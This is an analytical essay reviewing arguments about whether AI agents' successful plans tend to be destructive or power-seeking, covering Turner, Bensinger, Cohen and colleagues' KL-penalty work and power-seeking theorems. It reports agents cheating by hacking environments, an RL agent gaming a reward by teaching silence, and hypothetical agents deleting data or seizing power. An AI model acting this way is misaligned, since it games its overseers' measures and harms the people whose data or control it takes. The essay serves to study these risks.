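The view that most acceptable plans are mundane is therefore convincing about takeover on ordinary tasks but not about local damage. Defenders of adding rules to goals concede that a rule making human extinction much less likely may do little to prevent everyday accidents. Amodei's list of misbehaviour that researchers have already seen in AI systems includes laziness and cheating by hacking software environments. An agent can take either shortcut without seeking power.

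The damage from a short plan is usually local because most agents control only local things. But an agent that operates a dam could cause a disaster in one step by opening the gates at the wrong time. The number of steps needed for a catastrophe therefore protects people only if the agent doesn't start out close to causing one.

The remaining case for mundane plans rests on the agent's habits and on what it cares about beyond the task. An experienced administrator makes a backup although it takes longer, partly from training and partly because the firm will need its data tomorrow. An AI agent might make one for similar reasons, as Amodei's account of learned personas and the restaurant example both suggest. A reckless agent that cares only about success and has no such habits would have neither reason. For that agent, the share of destructive plans could be well above the share of takeover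 plans, and would probably be highest where careful work takes the most extra steps.

Short plans are easier for the people supervising such an agent to check, because there are fewer of them. An agent with 20 possible commands has 8,420 plans of three steps or fewer, and a program could try them all on a copy of the system and flag the ones that do damage. The same agent has about ten trillion plans of ten steps. Real commands also take file names and settings, which multiplies both numbers, so a complete check is realistic only for an agent with narrow permissions.

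## The case that no share exists until plans are weighted

Part of the disagreement comes from different guesses about which plans an agent is likely to consider. Bensinger weights plans by length, while Amodei expects AI models to work mostly as people do. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that nobody can predict the danger without such a guess.

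Turner is answering Zack M. Davis, another writer on AI, who had said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. He uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search method, so the term applies even to a chess program.

In Turner's example, you have a few minutes in a long hallway. A one-way door at one end leads to apples, and a one-way door at the other leads to bananas. You can't eat both, whatever you want or however you think, but the situation doesn't determine whether you eat an apple, a banana or nothing. In the same way, facts about the shared drive determine which plans would free 20 gigabytes, but not which of them the agent carries out.

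### Most goals and most plans

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Turner thinks Davis and Bensinger are instead claiming that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous, which he calls success-conditioned convergence.

Most plans can be destructive without most goals leading to destruction, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 95% of the ways to free space on a drive would destroy something, but agents with all sorts of goals always choose to empty the trash folder. Conversely, maximisers with nearly any goal may all seize resources for a slightly better chance of success, even if hardly any of the available plans involve doing so.

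"Most plans" also has no meaning until someone says how to count them. Anyone can lengthen a plan by adding a pause at the end, then another, so there are infinitely many harmless plans and infinitely many destructive ones, and dividing one infinity by the other gives no share. Weighting the plans does give a share, but Turner argues that a weighting meant to predict an AI's behaviour is already an assumption about how that AI chooses.

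Bensinger weights plans by length, so his claim is definite. Whether most successful plans are lethal under that weighting depends only on logic and physics. Turner's objection applies when someone uses the answer to predict what an AI will do.

### The alignment tax

Turner separates what reality contributes from what the agent contributes by comparing two ways of choosing a plan. One picks the plan most likely to succeed, and the other picks the safe plan most likely to succeed. The alignment tax is the difference between the two plans' chances of success. For example, if the best plan for emulating a brain had a 60% chance of success and the best safe plan had a 45% chance, the tax would be 15 percentage points.

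When no safe plan exists, the danger comes from attempting the task, no matter who attempts it. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever. He notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks ordinary hard goals are like this. When safe plans are easy to find, the tax is zero, and any danger comes from how the AI chooses a plan.

Most tasks presumably fall between these extremes. The facts of the task then determine how much an agent must give up to act safely, and the agent's psychology determines whether it does so, whether it is willing to lie, and which plans it considers next. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that is likely to succeed and keep looking. Turner doubts that "MechaHitler", a persona that xAI's chatbot Grok adopted in 2025, would do the same.

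Some people would reply that companies will deploy success maximisers because such systems earn more. Turner answers that this is an argument about economic competition, and that it again requires assumptions about how somebody trades safety for success.

The tax is a good measure for an agent that maximises its chance of success, but it can mislead about an indifferent one. Suppose 999 destructive plans and one harmless plan all work 99% of the time. The tax is zero because the harmless plan works as often as the others, yet an agent that chooses among these plans at random picks a destructive one 99.9% of the time. An agent that rejects destructive plans would need about 1,000 draws to find the harmless one, and the tax doesn't count that search.

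Conversely, if seizing resources counts as unsafe, the tax is four points in the earlier example, where ordinary plans succeed 95% of the time and plans that seize resources succeed 99%. A maximiser always seizes resources there, while an agent that picks plans at random almost never does.

Turner at one point says that people who think the danger comes from the task assume plans are chosen as a maximiser would choose them. Later he describes Bensinger's argument as a random draw of plans, weighted by length, with the failed plans discarded. This is closer to what Bensinger wrote, and an indifferent agent also chooses this way.

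### The conjecture Turner grants

Turner doesn't argue that advanced AI would be safe, and he allows that someone might validly make a weaker conjecture than Bensinger's. Training an AI hard for success may by default give it a way of choosing plans that favors dangerous ones, largely because unsafe plans are so dense. This would be nearly as alarming as Bensinger's claim, but it concerns what training produces, so observing trained systems could provide evidence for or against it.

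One commenter objected that Turner's "psychology" amounts to a weighting over everything an AI might do, rather than a description of how it makes decisions. On this definition, the commenter argued, a perfect safety filter counts as psychology because it gives unsafe actions zero weight. Turner's claim that the choice depends on psychology is hard to dispute partly because he defines psychology so broadly. If psychology includes everything that affects the choice, the claim is true by definition and gives no information about how often real systems choose destructively.

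### Gas in two containers

The best reply came from a commenter under Turner's post, who accepts that the way of choosing always matters in principle. In the commenter's example, two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, and you try to close the door when more than 55% of the particles are on the left. You will fail, and a good explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles have more than 55% on one side.

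A device could in principle succeed where you fail, by tracking the particles and moving the door extremely fast so that they pass in only one direction. Strictly speaking, the result depends on how the door moves, but predicting that you will fail doesn't require studying how you move your arm.

This explanation quickly gets stronger as the number of particles grows. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, 100 particles put more than 55% on the left about 14% of the time. With 1,000 particles this happens about one time in 1,400, and with 10,000 particles less than one time in 10²³. A real container holds vastly more than 10,000 particles, so the chance is smaller still.

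The commenter suggested that AI might be similar. Consider all the computer programs of a given length that, when run, lead to a working device for uploading minds. If nearly all of them kill everyone, that could be basically why a real AI that builds the device would kill everyone too. The commenter had no firm view on whether this is true, but thought that pointing out that a safer way of choosing is possible would not be enough to refute it.

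Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way people generate a distribution over them. He added that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its tax. The commenter thought it could be fair to blame the space if an equal or length-based weighting is understood, as people do with the gas. Neither showed whether AI planning is like the gas.

### What would decide whether planning is like the gas

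Two quantities matter here. Suppose there are R destructive plans for every harmless one under some simple count, and the agent's way of choosing makes each harmless plan F times as likely as each destructive one. Then

destructive share = R ÷ (R + F)

For the gas, R is astronomically large, and a person closing a door cannot favour lopsided arrangements, so F is about 1. Nobody has measured R or F for plans. If R were a million, an agent with an F of 1,000 would choose a destructive plan 99.9% of the time, while an agent with an F of a billion would do so 0.1% of the time.

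A large F may be easier to achieve for plans than for gas. The device has to deal with each particle separately, whereas a single habit, such as asking the owner before deleting anything, excludes many destructive plans at once. But if Yudkowsky is right that no short list of prohibitions covers what people care about, a few good habits will leave gaps, and F will be small for the plans that fall into them. F would also have to rise as tasks get harder, since R presumably rises when ordinary plans stop working.

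Experiments could also test the analogy without measuring R. How you close the door makes no difference to the gas. If AI systems with very different training took destructive routes about equally often on the same hard task, the count of plans would explain the rates well. If the rates differed widely, how the systems choose plans would explain more. Similar rates would be weaker evidence than different ones, because companies train their systems on much the same text and by similar methods, so the systems might share habits.

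### Whether training resembles a draw by length

Bensinger links random plans to real AI by claiming that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of human geniuses. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed an early draft of this claim in a reply that Bensinger copied under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Pope called Bensinger's intuition about gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, "wildly wrong". Gradient descent adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, and Pope argued that this is nothing like picking at random among all the networks that make few errors in training. He also pointed out that human plans don't look random, which is evidence against the idea that layers of search tend to produce random-looking plans.

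A commenter answered that even if Pope was right about gradient descent, it still drew at random, just with a different weighting. Pope replied that any training process fits that description, and that to predict disaster one would have to say what the weighting is and how it differs from the one behind human plans. Another commenter thought a difference was enough, since an arbitrary weighting unlike ours would probably not produce plans like ours. Pope answered that people's learning biases also differ without making their values incompatible, and that training on human data makes a network's biases somewhat more human. Even so, he expected a full review of the evidence to favour his side only slightly or moderately.

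Drawing at random may also be less alarming than it sounds. One commenter on Bensinger's post maintained that gradient descent gives results quite similar to restarting a network with random settings until one happens to fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, likewise argue that the bias of gradient descent isn't needed to explain why networks do well on new data. In a toy example, they deliberately made networks fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples. Such networks exist, but ordinary training gives no sign of them. If training is like a random draw, the draw strongly favours networks that handle new examples correctly. That is only partly reassuring, because a destructive plan that succeeds may be a correct way to generalise from training for success.

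None of this work is about the length of plans. A commenter distinguished a weighting that favours short plans from one that favours simple networks, which may write long plans. The two can differ greatly. In the server update, the careful plan has four more steps than the careless one. If each step takes ten bits to write down, weighting by length makes the careful plan about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times rarer. But a network trained on administrators' work could learn the whole careful routine as a single habit.

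Other commenters doubted the claim even for plans weighted by length. One expected that a complete plan to take over the world might be longer than a harmless plan that also works. Takeover plans may have more variations that succeed, but these would have to make up for the extra length. If a takeover plan took 50 more bits to specify and had 2³⁰ equally long variations, those variations together would have about a millionth of the weight of the one harmless plan (2³⁰ ÷ 2⁵⁰). The same commenter noted that if an AI takes the first plan that seems good enough, the danger depends on its learned biases, which is an empirical matter.

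Another commenter agreed that short successful plans are mostly dangerous, but thought that most of them would probably consist of running some untested program, which would turn out to be a powerful AI, and doing what it recommends. The commenter called the space of short programs "incredibly cursed and malign" and thought that it gives little idea of how AI will go in practice. Bensinger replied that this adds a step to the explanation without changing the conclusion. He prefers to speak of action sequences because that makes it clear why a plan stays dangerous when people carry it out. His reply defends the claim about random plans, but it doesn't show that a trained system would choose plans in a similar way.

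In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects to such counts more generally. The chance of assembling the protein for green colour vision from scratch is tiny, but that protein is about 96% similar to the one for red, so evolution could get from one to the other by small changes. Developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. On this view, the number of possible dangerous minds matters only if developers pick minds at random. Gyges mainly attacks arguments about possible minds and goals, so the objection applies only indirectly to Bensinger, who considers only plans that succeed. It is also strongest for small steps from systems that people already understand, and Gyges accepts that incautious developers could still reach a disaster.

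### Diagnostic dilution

A critic on the forum LessWrong makes a related complaint about *The Problem*, an essay in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The critic says the essay's argument loses information between steps, an error they call diagnostic dilution.

It is a mistake to replace a specific fact with a vaguer one that follows from it, and then reason only from the vaguer one. For example, the number of children a stranger has is a non-negative 32-bit integer, and almost all of those are above a million. If you reason only from that, and ignore that the number counts children, you conclude that the stranger probably has more than a million children.

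The critic's deliberately simplified version of *The Problem* starts with a specific fact, that an AI does useful long tasks such as building football stadiums. It then describes the AI more vaguely, as a goal-driven agent. The argument is that goal-driven agents tend to eliminate threats, so this AI will too. But imagining the stadium being built shows only why the builder must plan, adapt and overcome obstacles, not that it must eliminate anyone.

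The critic's integer example also wrongly counts every integer equally, which puts the chance of a number above a million at more than 99.9%. A commenter pointed out that the integers people use are mostly small, and suggested that the chance of one being at least x falls roughly as x to the power −0.2. That lowers the chance of a number above a million to about 6%. This weighting removes most of the error, but 6% is still absurdly high for a number of children. Removing the rest requires specific knowledge of how many children people have.

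In Bensinger's thought experiment, we know only that the plan would succeed. For a real AI we would know more, such as what text it learned from and how earlier versions behaved, and an estimate that ignores this would be diluted in the critic's sense. Bensinger addresses this with his claim about current machine learning, which is meant to show that the extra knowledge makes little difference. His answer therefore depends heavily on a claim that he himself qualifies.

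The critic sees two ways to rescue the argument in *The Problem*. One is to imagine a builder that has to deal with attacks, for example from hackers or a hostile state. The other is to suppose that a sufficiently capable AI picks up the traits of goal-driven agents in general. The critic doubts this, because a stadium builder made of many well-tested systems, or one trained in a realistic simulation, would need only the behaviour it had already shown.

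Commenters replied that even a stadium builder has to handle trespassers, dishonest contractors and hostile regulators. One also argued that the specific fact can change the answer drastically only if it describes an unusual case. If 99% of goal-driven agents eliminated threats and only 10% of stadium builders did, stadium builders could make up at most about 1% of goal-driven agents. The critic thought this condition was easy to meet, since any one task is a tiny part of what such agents might do. But the commenter meant everything that does long tasks, which is a much larger group, and its size depends on how one weights the possible agents.

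Another commenter noted that building a stadium has an end point, unlike running one for as much income as possible, a goal that control of the world economy would help achieve. This suggests the critic's case is stronger for bounded tasks than for AI in general.

### Refutation or burden of proof

Turner's objection refutes the strongest version of the claim, that the danger comes from the task alone, however the AI chooses a plan. It doesn't refute Bensinger's claim, because he specifies how to count plans, weighting them by length. His claim may still be false, for instance because takeover plans are too long.

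The objection shifts the burden of proof to anyone who argues from random plans to real AI. They have to show either that training produces something close to a random draw of plans weighted by length, or that destructive plans dominate under every plausible weighting, just as uneven arrangements of gas in a room stay rare however the door is closed. The discussion under Bensinger's post establishes neither.

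One commenter there put the burden of proof on those who expect things to go well, because AI systems seemed likely to be more alien than actual aliens. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to build a system that might kill everyone, but it isn't evidence about how large the share is. Those who expect a small share also need to support their claim that the agent favours harmless plans strongly enough and continues to do so on hard tasks.

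Turner's objection applies more narrowly to indifferent agents, because the part of their psychology that matters is the order in which they think of plans. His own examples, an AI that is averse to lying and one that hates people, are not indifferent. Amodei's account of learned habits suggests that an indifferent agent's destructive share is small on familiar tasks, while Turner's weaker conjecture gives a reason to expect a large share if training rewards success by any route.

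## The same task under five ways of weighting plans

In a small version of the shared drive task, you can calculate the destructive share exactly and see how much it depends on the weighting. Suppose the agent must now free at least 30 gigabytes, and the drive holds ten folders of 10 gigabytes each. Five are caches, which programs can rebuild. Each of the other five holds the only copy of somebody's data. A plan is a set of folders to delete. It meets the goal if it includes at least three folders, and it is destructive if it includes any data folder. The harm is local, since a few people lose their work.

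### Five weightings

The simplest weighting counts every successful set equally. Ten folders make 1,024 possible sets (2¹⁰). The empty set, the ten sets of one folder and the 45 sets of two free too little space, which leaves 968 successful sets. Of these, 16 consist entirely of caches: ten with three caches, five with four and one with all five. The other 952, or 98.3%, are destructive.

Most of those sets delete more than the task needs. If only sets of exactly three folders count, there are 120, and ten of them contain no data folder. The other 110, or 91.7%, contain at least one.

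A less strict way to favour short plans is to keep all 968 sets but multiply a set's weight by one-tenth for each deletion. A set of three then weighs 0.001 and a set of four 0.0001. The harmless sets together weigh 10 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.01051. All 1,024 possible sets weigh 1.1¹⁰, and subtracting those with fewer than three folders leaves 1.1¹⁰ − 1 − 10 × 0.1 − 45 × 0.01, or about 0.14374, for the successful sets. The destructive share is 92.7%.

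Suppose the data folders are locked, so deleting one takes an extra step. Only sets of exactly three folders count, and each data folder in a set multiplies its weight by one-tenth. Of the 120 sets, ten have no data folder, 50 have one, 50 have two and ten have three. The total weights of these groups are 10, 5, 0.5 and 0.01, which add up to 15.51. The destructive sets account for 5.51 of this, or 35.5%.

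The last weighting models a careful administrator, who is very unlikely to delete anybody's only copy. Each data folder in a set now multiplies the set's weight by one-thousandth instead of one-tenth. The destructive sets have a total weight of about 0.05 and the harmless ones 10, so the destructive share falls to 0.5%.

| Which sets count | How much each counts | Destructive share |
|---|---|---|
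| All successful sets | Equally | 98.3% |
| Exactly three folders | Equally | 91.7% |
| All successful sets | One-tenth per deletion | 92.7% |
| Exactly three folders | One-tenth per data folder | 35.5% |
| Exactly three folders | One-thousandth per data folder | 0.5% |

The folders and the goal are the same in every row, so any difference in the share of destructive plans comes from the weighting, which illustrates Turner's argument. Favouring short plans lowers that share by less than seven percentage points, since deleting somebody's thesis takes as many steps as deleting a cache. A stronger preference for short plans couldn't lower it further, because 110 of the 120 shortest successful sets include a data folder.

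The penalty on data folders accounts for nearly all the difference. If the factor of one-thousandth applies to all 968 sets, with no preference for short ones, the share is still only 0.8%.

The locks help because they make destruction longer than safety. An administrator can add them without changing the agent, although they only work if the agent favours short plans. Even then, more than a third of the weight stays on destructive sets, because there are five times as many sets with one data folder as with none. For small factors, the share is roughly five times the factor. Reducing it to one in a million would take a factor of about one in five million, and nobody could tell by watching an administrator for a few years whether they were that careful. (Other targets and other mixes of folders would give different figures.)

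### Learning what people avoid

Yudkowsky's argument about wishes suggests that nobody can write out the careful administrator's weighting for every task, but a system could learn it from records of what people do. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent picking at random from the best fraction q of the plans in such a weighting raises the destructive share by a factor of at most 1/q. Choosing from the best tenth would therefore raise a 0.5% share to at most 5%. That guarantee is useful only if the learned weighting is right, including in situations that the records don't cover.

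Developers often build language models by training a model to predict human text, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on some score, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The penalty is supposed to keep the agent from doing anything people wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may not, because the original model only imitates people.

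The usual measure of how far the agent has strayed from the imitator is the KL divergence. Roughly, it is the average evidence, in units called nats, that someone watching the agent would get that its actions came from the agent and not the imitator. Always doing something that the imitator does with probability p gives a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. Under the careful administrator's weighting, destructive plans have a probability of 0.5%, so an agent with a limit of 5.3 nats could delete data every time. If the imitator gave destructive plans a probability of zero, no finite limit would allow this.

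An agent can also stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people being imitated. Suppose people never do some harmful thing, but the imitator does it one time in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

More data may not solve this, even though a better imitator would make fewer such mistakes. The reason for doubt is the paper's main theorem, which is about an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs.

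Suppose the records show administrators deleting only caches. One hypothesis is that they always do this. Another is that they do it until the firm installs its first tape drive, and then delete whatever frees the most space. If the firm has never had a tape drive, both hypotheses fit the records equally well, and a million more such records won't favor either one. The second hypothesis is longer because it also has to describe the tape drive's arrival and the new aim. If that takes 20 more bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. When the tape drive arrives, an agent rewarded for freeing space can start to behave as the second hypothesis predicts, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be no more than about 14 nats.

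The theorem generalises this. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns close to the highest possible score, and its divergence from the imitator is limited by the length of a description of the event, the score and one further number. This holds however safely the people behaved. The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

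The theorem applies to agents that maximise a score. An indifferent agent that drew its plans directly from the imitator would act on the tape-drive hypothesis only about one time in a million. But the new event might make the familiar plans fail, and then rare plans could make up most of those that succeed, as plans that seize resources did when the goal was hard. Imitation therefore seems to protect an indifferent agent well while people's usual methods work, but much less once those methods fail.

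A less dramatic failure is probably more common. An imitator might learn the factor of one-thousandth from familiar kinds of data folder, then meet a kind that no administrator in the records handled. If it were unsure enough to use a factor of one-tenth instead, the share would return to 35.5%.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

No computer can run the ideal imitator. To find out whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral, which had been trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent was rewarded for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), its divergence from the imitator was limited to either 10 or 20 nats.

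With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent also changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to reach the same silence and succeeded part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

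Ten nats are enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator does in about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral gave silence a higher probability than it has in real conversations, and the agent exploited the difference.

The agent used most of its nats at the start. Once the conversation contained a few empty replies, Mixtral gave further ones a higher probability, so the agent could stay silent while using almost no more nats. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A limit per word is therefore misleading, because even a small one adds up over a long task, and the agent can use the total on one change of course.

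The experiment used one language model, one reward and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. It supports the idea that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would avoid. It doesn't test the argument about new events, because a conversation between a teacher and a student is not new. The researchers also accept that it doesn't confirm their claim that high-scoring behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

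### Asking when the records run out

The proposed remedy is an imitator that may stop and ask a person for help when its hypotheses disagree. It keeps the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one plausible hypothesis implies that administrators never delete folders of a certain kind, deleting one gets a probability of zero, and no budget is large enough to allow it. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks for help.

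Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent is at least as close to the people as it is to this cautious imitator, provided the set includes a correct hypothesis about them. In the folder example, the agent would delete the three familiar caches without asking and ask about the folder nobody had seen before. Earlier work by Cohen shows that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total over unlimited time, so requests eventually become rare.

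Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. An agent limited to what people might do could also miss much of what a superhuman system could achieve, and developers may not accept that loss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses the related idea of making agents optimise less strongly, and predicts that this would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

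*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that needs only several existing models and draws an output from one of them at random. In its strictest form, it keeps the output with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it divided by the average across the models. If three models gave a destructive command probabilities of 10%, 10% and 0.1%, the algorithm would keep the command about 1.5% of the time it was drawn. After a fixed number of rejected draws, it gives no answer. One cautious model can therefore block a plan that the others would accept. But if all the models learned from the same records, they may all lack caution about an event the records don't cover.

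### Counting plans exactly

The ten-folder task can be worked out by hand, but larger tasks need a program. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) provides one for classical planning, where a person describes a task by its starting state, its goal and the available actions. The paper defines the probability of a query as the share of plans up to a given length that satisfy it. In its example, a researcher has to give a conference talk and can get ready first or go straight there. One of the two plans of up to four steps includes "get ready", so the probability of that action is 50%.

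The probability of the query "this plan deletes a data folder" is the destructive share with every plan weighted equally. The limit on length keeps the number of plans finite, but it also affects the answer. Speck's plans are ordered sequences, so deleting the same three folders in a different order is a different plan. With at most three deletions, 60 of the 720 successful sequences are harmless, and the share is 91.7% as before. With at most four, 180 of 5,760 are harmless, and the share is 96.9%. If the only limit is that the agent can delete each folder once, 300 of 9,864,000 are harmless, and the share is 99.997%. The share rises because longer sets have more possible orders and are nearly always destructive.

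The program, Planalyst, translates a planning task into a logical formula that has exactly one solution for each plan, then converts the formula into a form that allows fast counting without listing the plans. Speck and colleagues tried it on 1,094 tasks from planning competitions, with 30 minutes for each. When plans could be no longer than the best length already known, Planalyst counted them in 335 tasks, and a rival program that lists plans did so in 351. When the limit was 1.5 times that length, Planalyst managed 170 tasks and the rival 112. Some tasks had more than 10²¹ plans.

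So exact counting works on many small formal tasks and fails on most of the larger ones. Theory suggests that no method will always be fast. No known method is always fast even at deciding whether any plan of limited length uses a given action, and calculating the exact share of plans that use it is thought to be harder because it requires two counts. The easier question is still useful, because if a destructive action appears in every plan, no safe plan exists and no weighting can help.

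A firm could describe the commands available on one of its servers, mark the ones that lose data, and measure how the share of destructive plans changes when it removes a permission or adds a lock. Somebody would have to mark the harmful outcomes in advance, and would probably miss some. Planalyst can help a little, because it can also draw successful plans at random with equal probability. People could read a few hundred of these and look for harms that nobody had marked.

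Counting plans gives R, the number of destructive plans for each harmless one, in the earlier formula R ÷ (R + F). Predicting an agent's behaviour also requires F, which has to be estimated from the agent's observed choices. Among sets of exactly three folders, R is 11, so the careful administrator's share of 0.5% implies an F of about 2,200, meaning that each harmless set is about 2,200 times as likely to be chosen as the average destructive one.

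Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring both in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, although for unwanted plans instead of harmful ones. They gave AI agents travel and shopping tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, and calculated exactly which plans the user would accept. Some travel tasks had as many as 3 × 10²³ possible itineraries. They used the same method as we used above for the folders, counting the choices within each category, such as hotels and restaurants, by how much they please the user and what they cost, and then combining the counts.

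In one task, a three-day trip from Newark to Savannah, the user's stated request allowed 20 itineraries. The user would accept seven of them, or 35% if all are counted equally. When the researchers weighted each itinerary by how far its value to the user lay from the borderline of acceptance, the acceptable ones made up 58% of the total weight.

Acceptable plans were a median of 0.06% of all possible plans in travel and 0.49% in shopping. When Zhang and colleagues gave an AI planner the task but none of the user's preferences, it found an acceptable plan in 8% to 11% of travel tasks and 9% to 11% of shopping tasks, depending on the model. Those rates are more than 100 times the median share in travel and about 20 times the median share in shopping. The comparison is rough because it sets a median across tasks against a success rate, and a plan might be rejected only because it included a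 restaurant the user wouldn't like. But the planners clearly weren't weighting every plan equally. They also chose unacceptable plans about nine times in ten, even though they had presumably learned a good deal about what travellers and shoppers usually like.

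## What the theorems about satisficing agents prove

The folder task fixes one goal and counts the plans that meet it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, instead fix the agent's way of choosing and vary its goal. They prove that under many ways of choosing, including satisficing, most variants of any goal lead the agent into the larger of two sets of outcomes. An agent that survives and keeps its options open can usually reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, so they conclude that agents that choose in these ways tend to seek power.

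### Permuting a goal

Their first example reduces the video game Pac-Man to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives the ghost a score of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Permuting the goal means assigning the same three scores in a different order. The six possible orders form the goal's orbit. An agent that maximises its score goes left under the two orders that give the ghost 10, and right under the other four.

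The theorem applies to any decision rule with a setting that someone could change, such as a goal. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that the rule picks an outcome in set A when its setting is θ. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if every orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, each permutation turns it into one that makes B more likely than A.
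- The rule accepts all the new settings.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

If a rule is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Ties count for neither side. This follows because each setting that favours A yields n settings that favour B, and no setting is produced twice. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

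The theorem applies even when the setting is not a goal and the agent is simple. One of Turner and Tadepalli's rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left only if the number is 1, which gives a ratio of five to one against going left. Another tries out actions, learns the reward for each and then repeats the best one. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that always goes left, because changing the setting never changes what it does.

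### Two doors

Suppose door A leads to one outcome, a, and door B leads to two, b₁ and b₂. An indifferent satisficer picks at random among the acceptable outcomes, then goes through the door that leads to the one it picked.

| Acceptable outcomes | Chance of door A | Chance of door B | Favoured door |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 0% | A |
| b₁ | 0% | 100% | B |
| b₂ | 0% | 100% | B |
| a and b₁ | 50% | 50% | Tie |
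| a and b₂ | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| b₁ and b₂ | 0% | 100% | B |

If one outcome is acceptable, B wins for two of the three possible goals. If two are acceptable, B wins for one goal, the other two are ties, and A never wins. In both cases B wins for at least twice as many goals as A, as the theorem requires.

The same is true of any rule that depends only on the scores, not on which outcomes have them. If such a rule makes door A more likely than door B, then a is more likely than b₁ and b₂ together. Swapping the scores of a and b₁ makes b₁ more likely than the other two together, and swapping those of a and b₂ does the same for b₂. So each goal that favours A has two variants that favour B, even if the rule is designed to pick the lowest score.

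A satisficer therefore still tends to choose the door with more outcomes behind it. Averaged over the three goals, it goes through door B two-thirds of the time whether one or two outcomes are acceptable, and the figure is the same if all three are. In general, if a rule always picks an outcome and ignores which outcome is which, its average chance of ending up in B equals B's share of the outcomes. If 99 of 100 outcomes lay behind door B, the satisficer would go there 99% of the time on average, however low the threshold.

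The pull can disappear if the agent is biased towards some outcomes regardless of its goal. An agent that imitates the careful administrator has this kind of bias, because it avoids deleting other people's data no matter what storage target it is given.

### One goal out of an orbit

The theorem doesn't determine where in the orbit a working agent's particular goal lies. Suppose an agent could reach 1,000 outcomes, and 900 of them require it to seize power. A firm's request makes ten of the other 100 acceptable, so an agent that picks among those ten never seizes power. The orbit of this goal contains every way to choose ten acceptable outcomes out of 1,000, and in all but about one in 15 billion of these, at least one acceptable outcome requires seizing power. The firm is still safe because it didn't choose its request at random. In 2026, Turner pointed out this gap between convergence across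 goals and convergence across successful plans.

Thorstad makes a similar objection with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these make a crime the best choice. Thorstad denies that he is lucky not to have one of those 18, because his values came from a process that was very unlikely to produce the others. He adds that putting more crimes on the list would not make him more dangerous. He was objecting to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, but the objection applies here too, since both theorems count permuted goals.

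This objection doesn't remove the danger from indifference. Thorstad's values distinguish between helping the lady and robbing her, but an agent whose only goal is to get her handbag across the street can meet that goal by doing either. If the agent picks at random among the ways to meet it, the number of ways to rob her matters a great deal.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training could connect the orbit to real systems. They speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent. They also expect more capable training methods to be easier to redirect, so that most settings would eventually produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own argument. He adds that the choices designers will actually make matter, not what would happen if they used no judgement. His reply is convincing for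 goals that developers succeed in giving an agent, but weaker if training goes wrong in ways nobody can predict, because the resulting goal might then be closer to a random draw.

### What counts as an outcome

Which actions most goals favour can depend on whether the goals score actions or final situations. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli show that if an agent picks whichever first action has the highest reward, at least four times as many permuted goals favour the other actions as favour "down". They then suppose that every first action except "down" kills the player. In that case, most goals that score final situations favour "down", because a dead player can reach hardly any of those situations.

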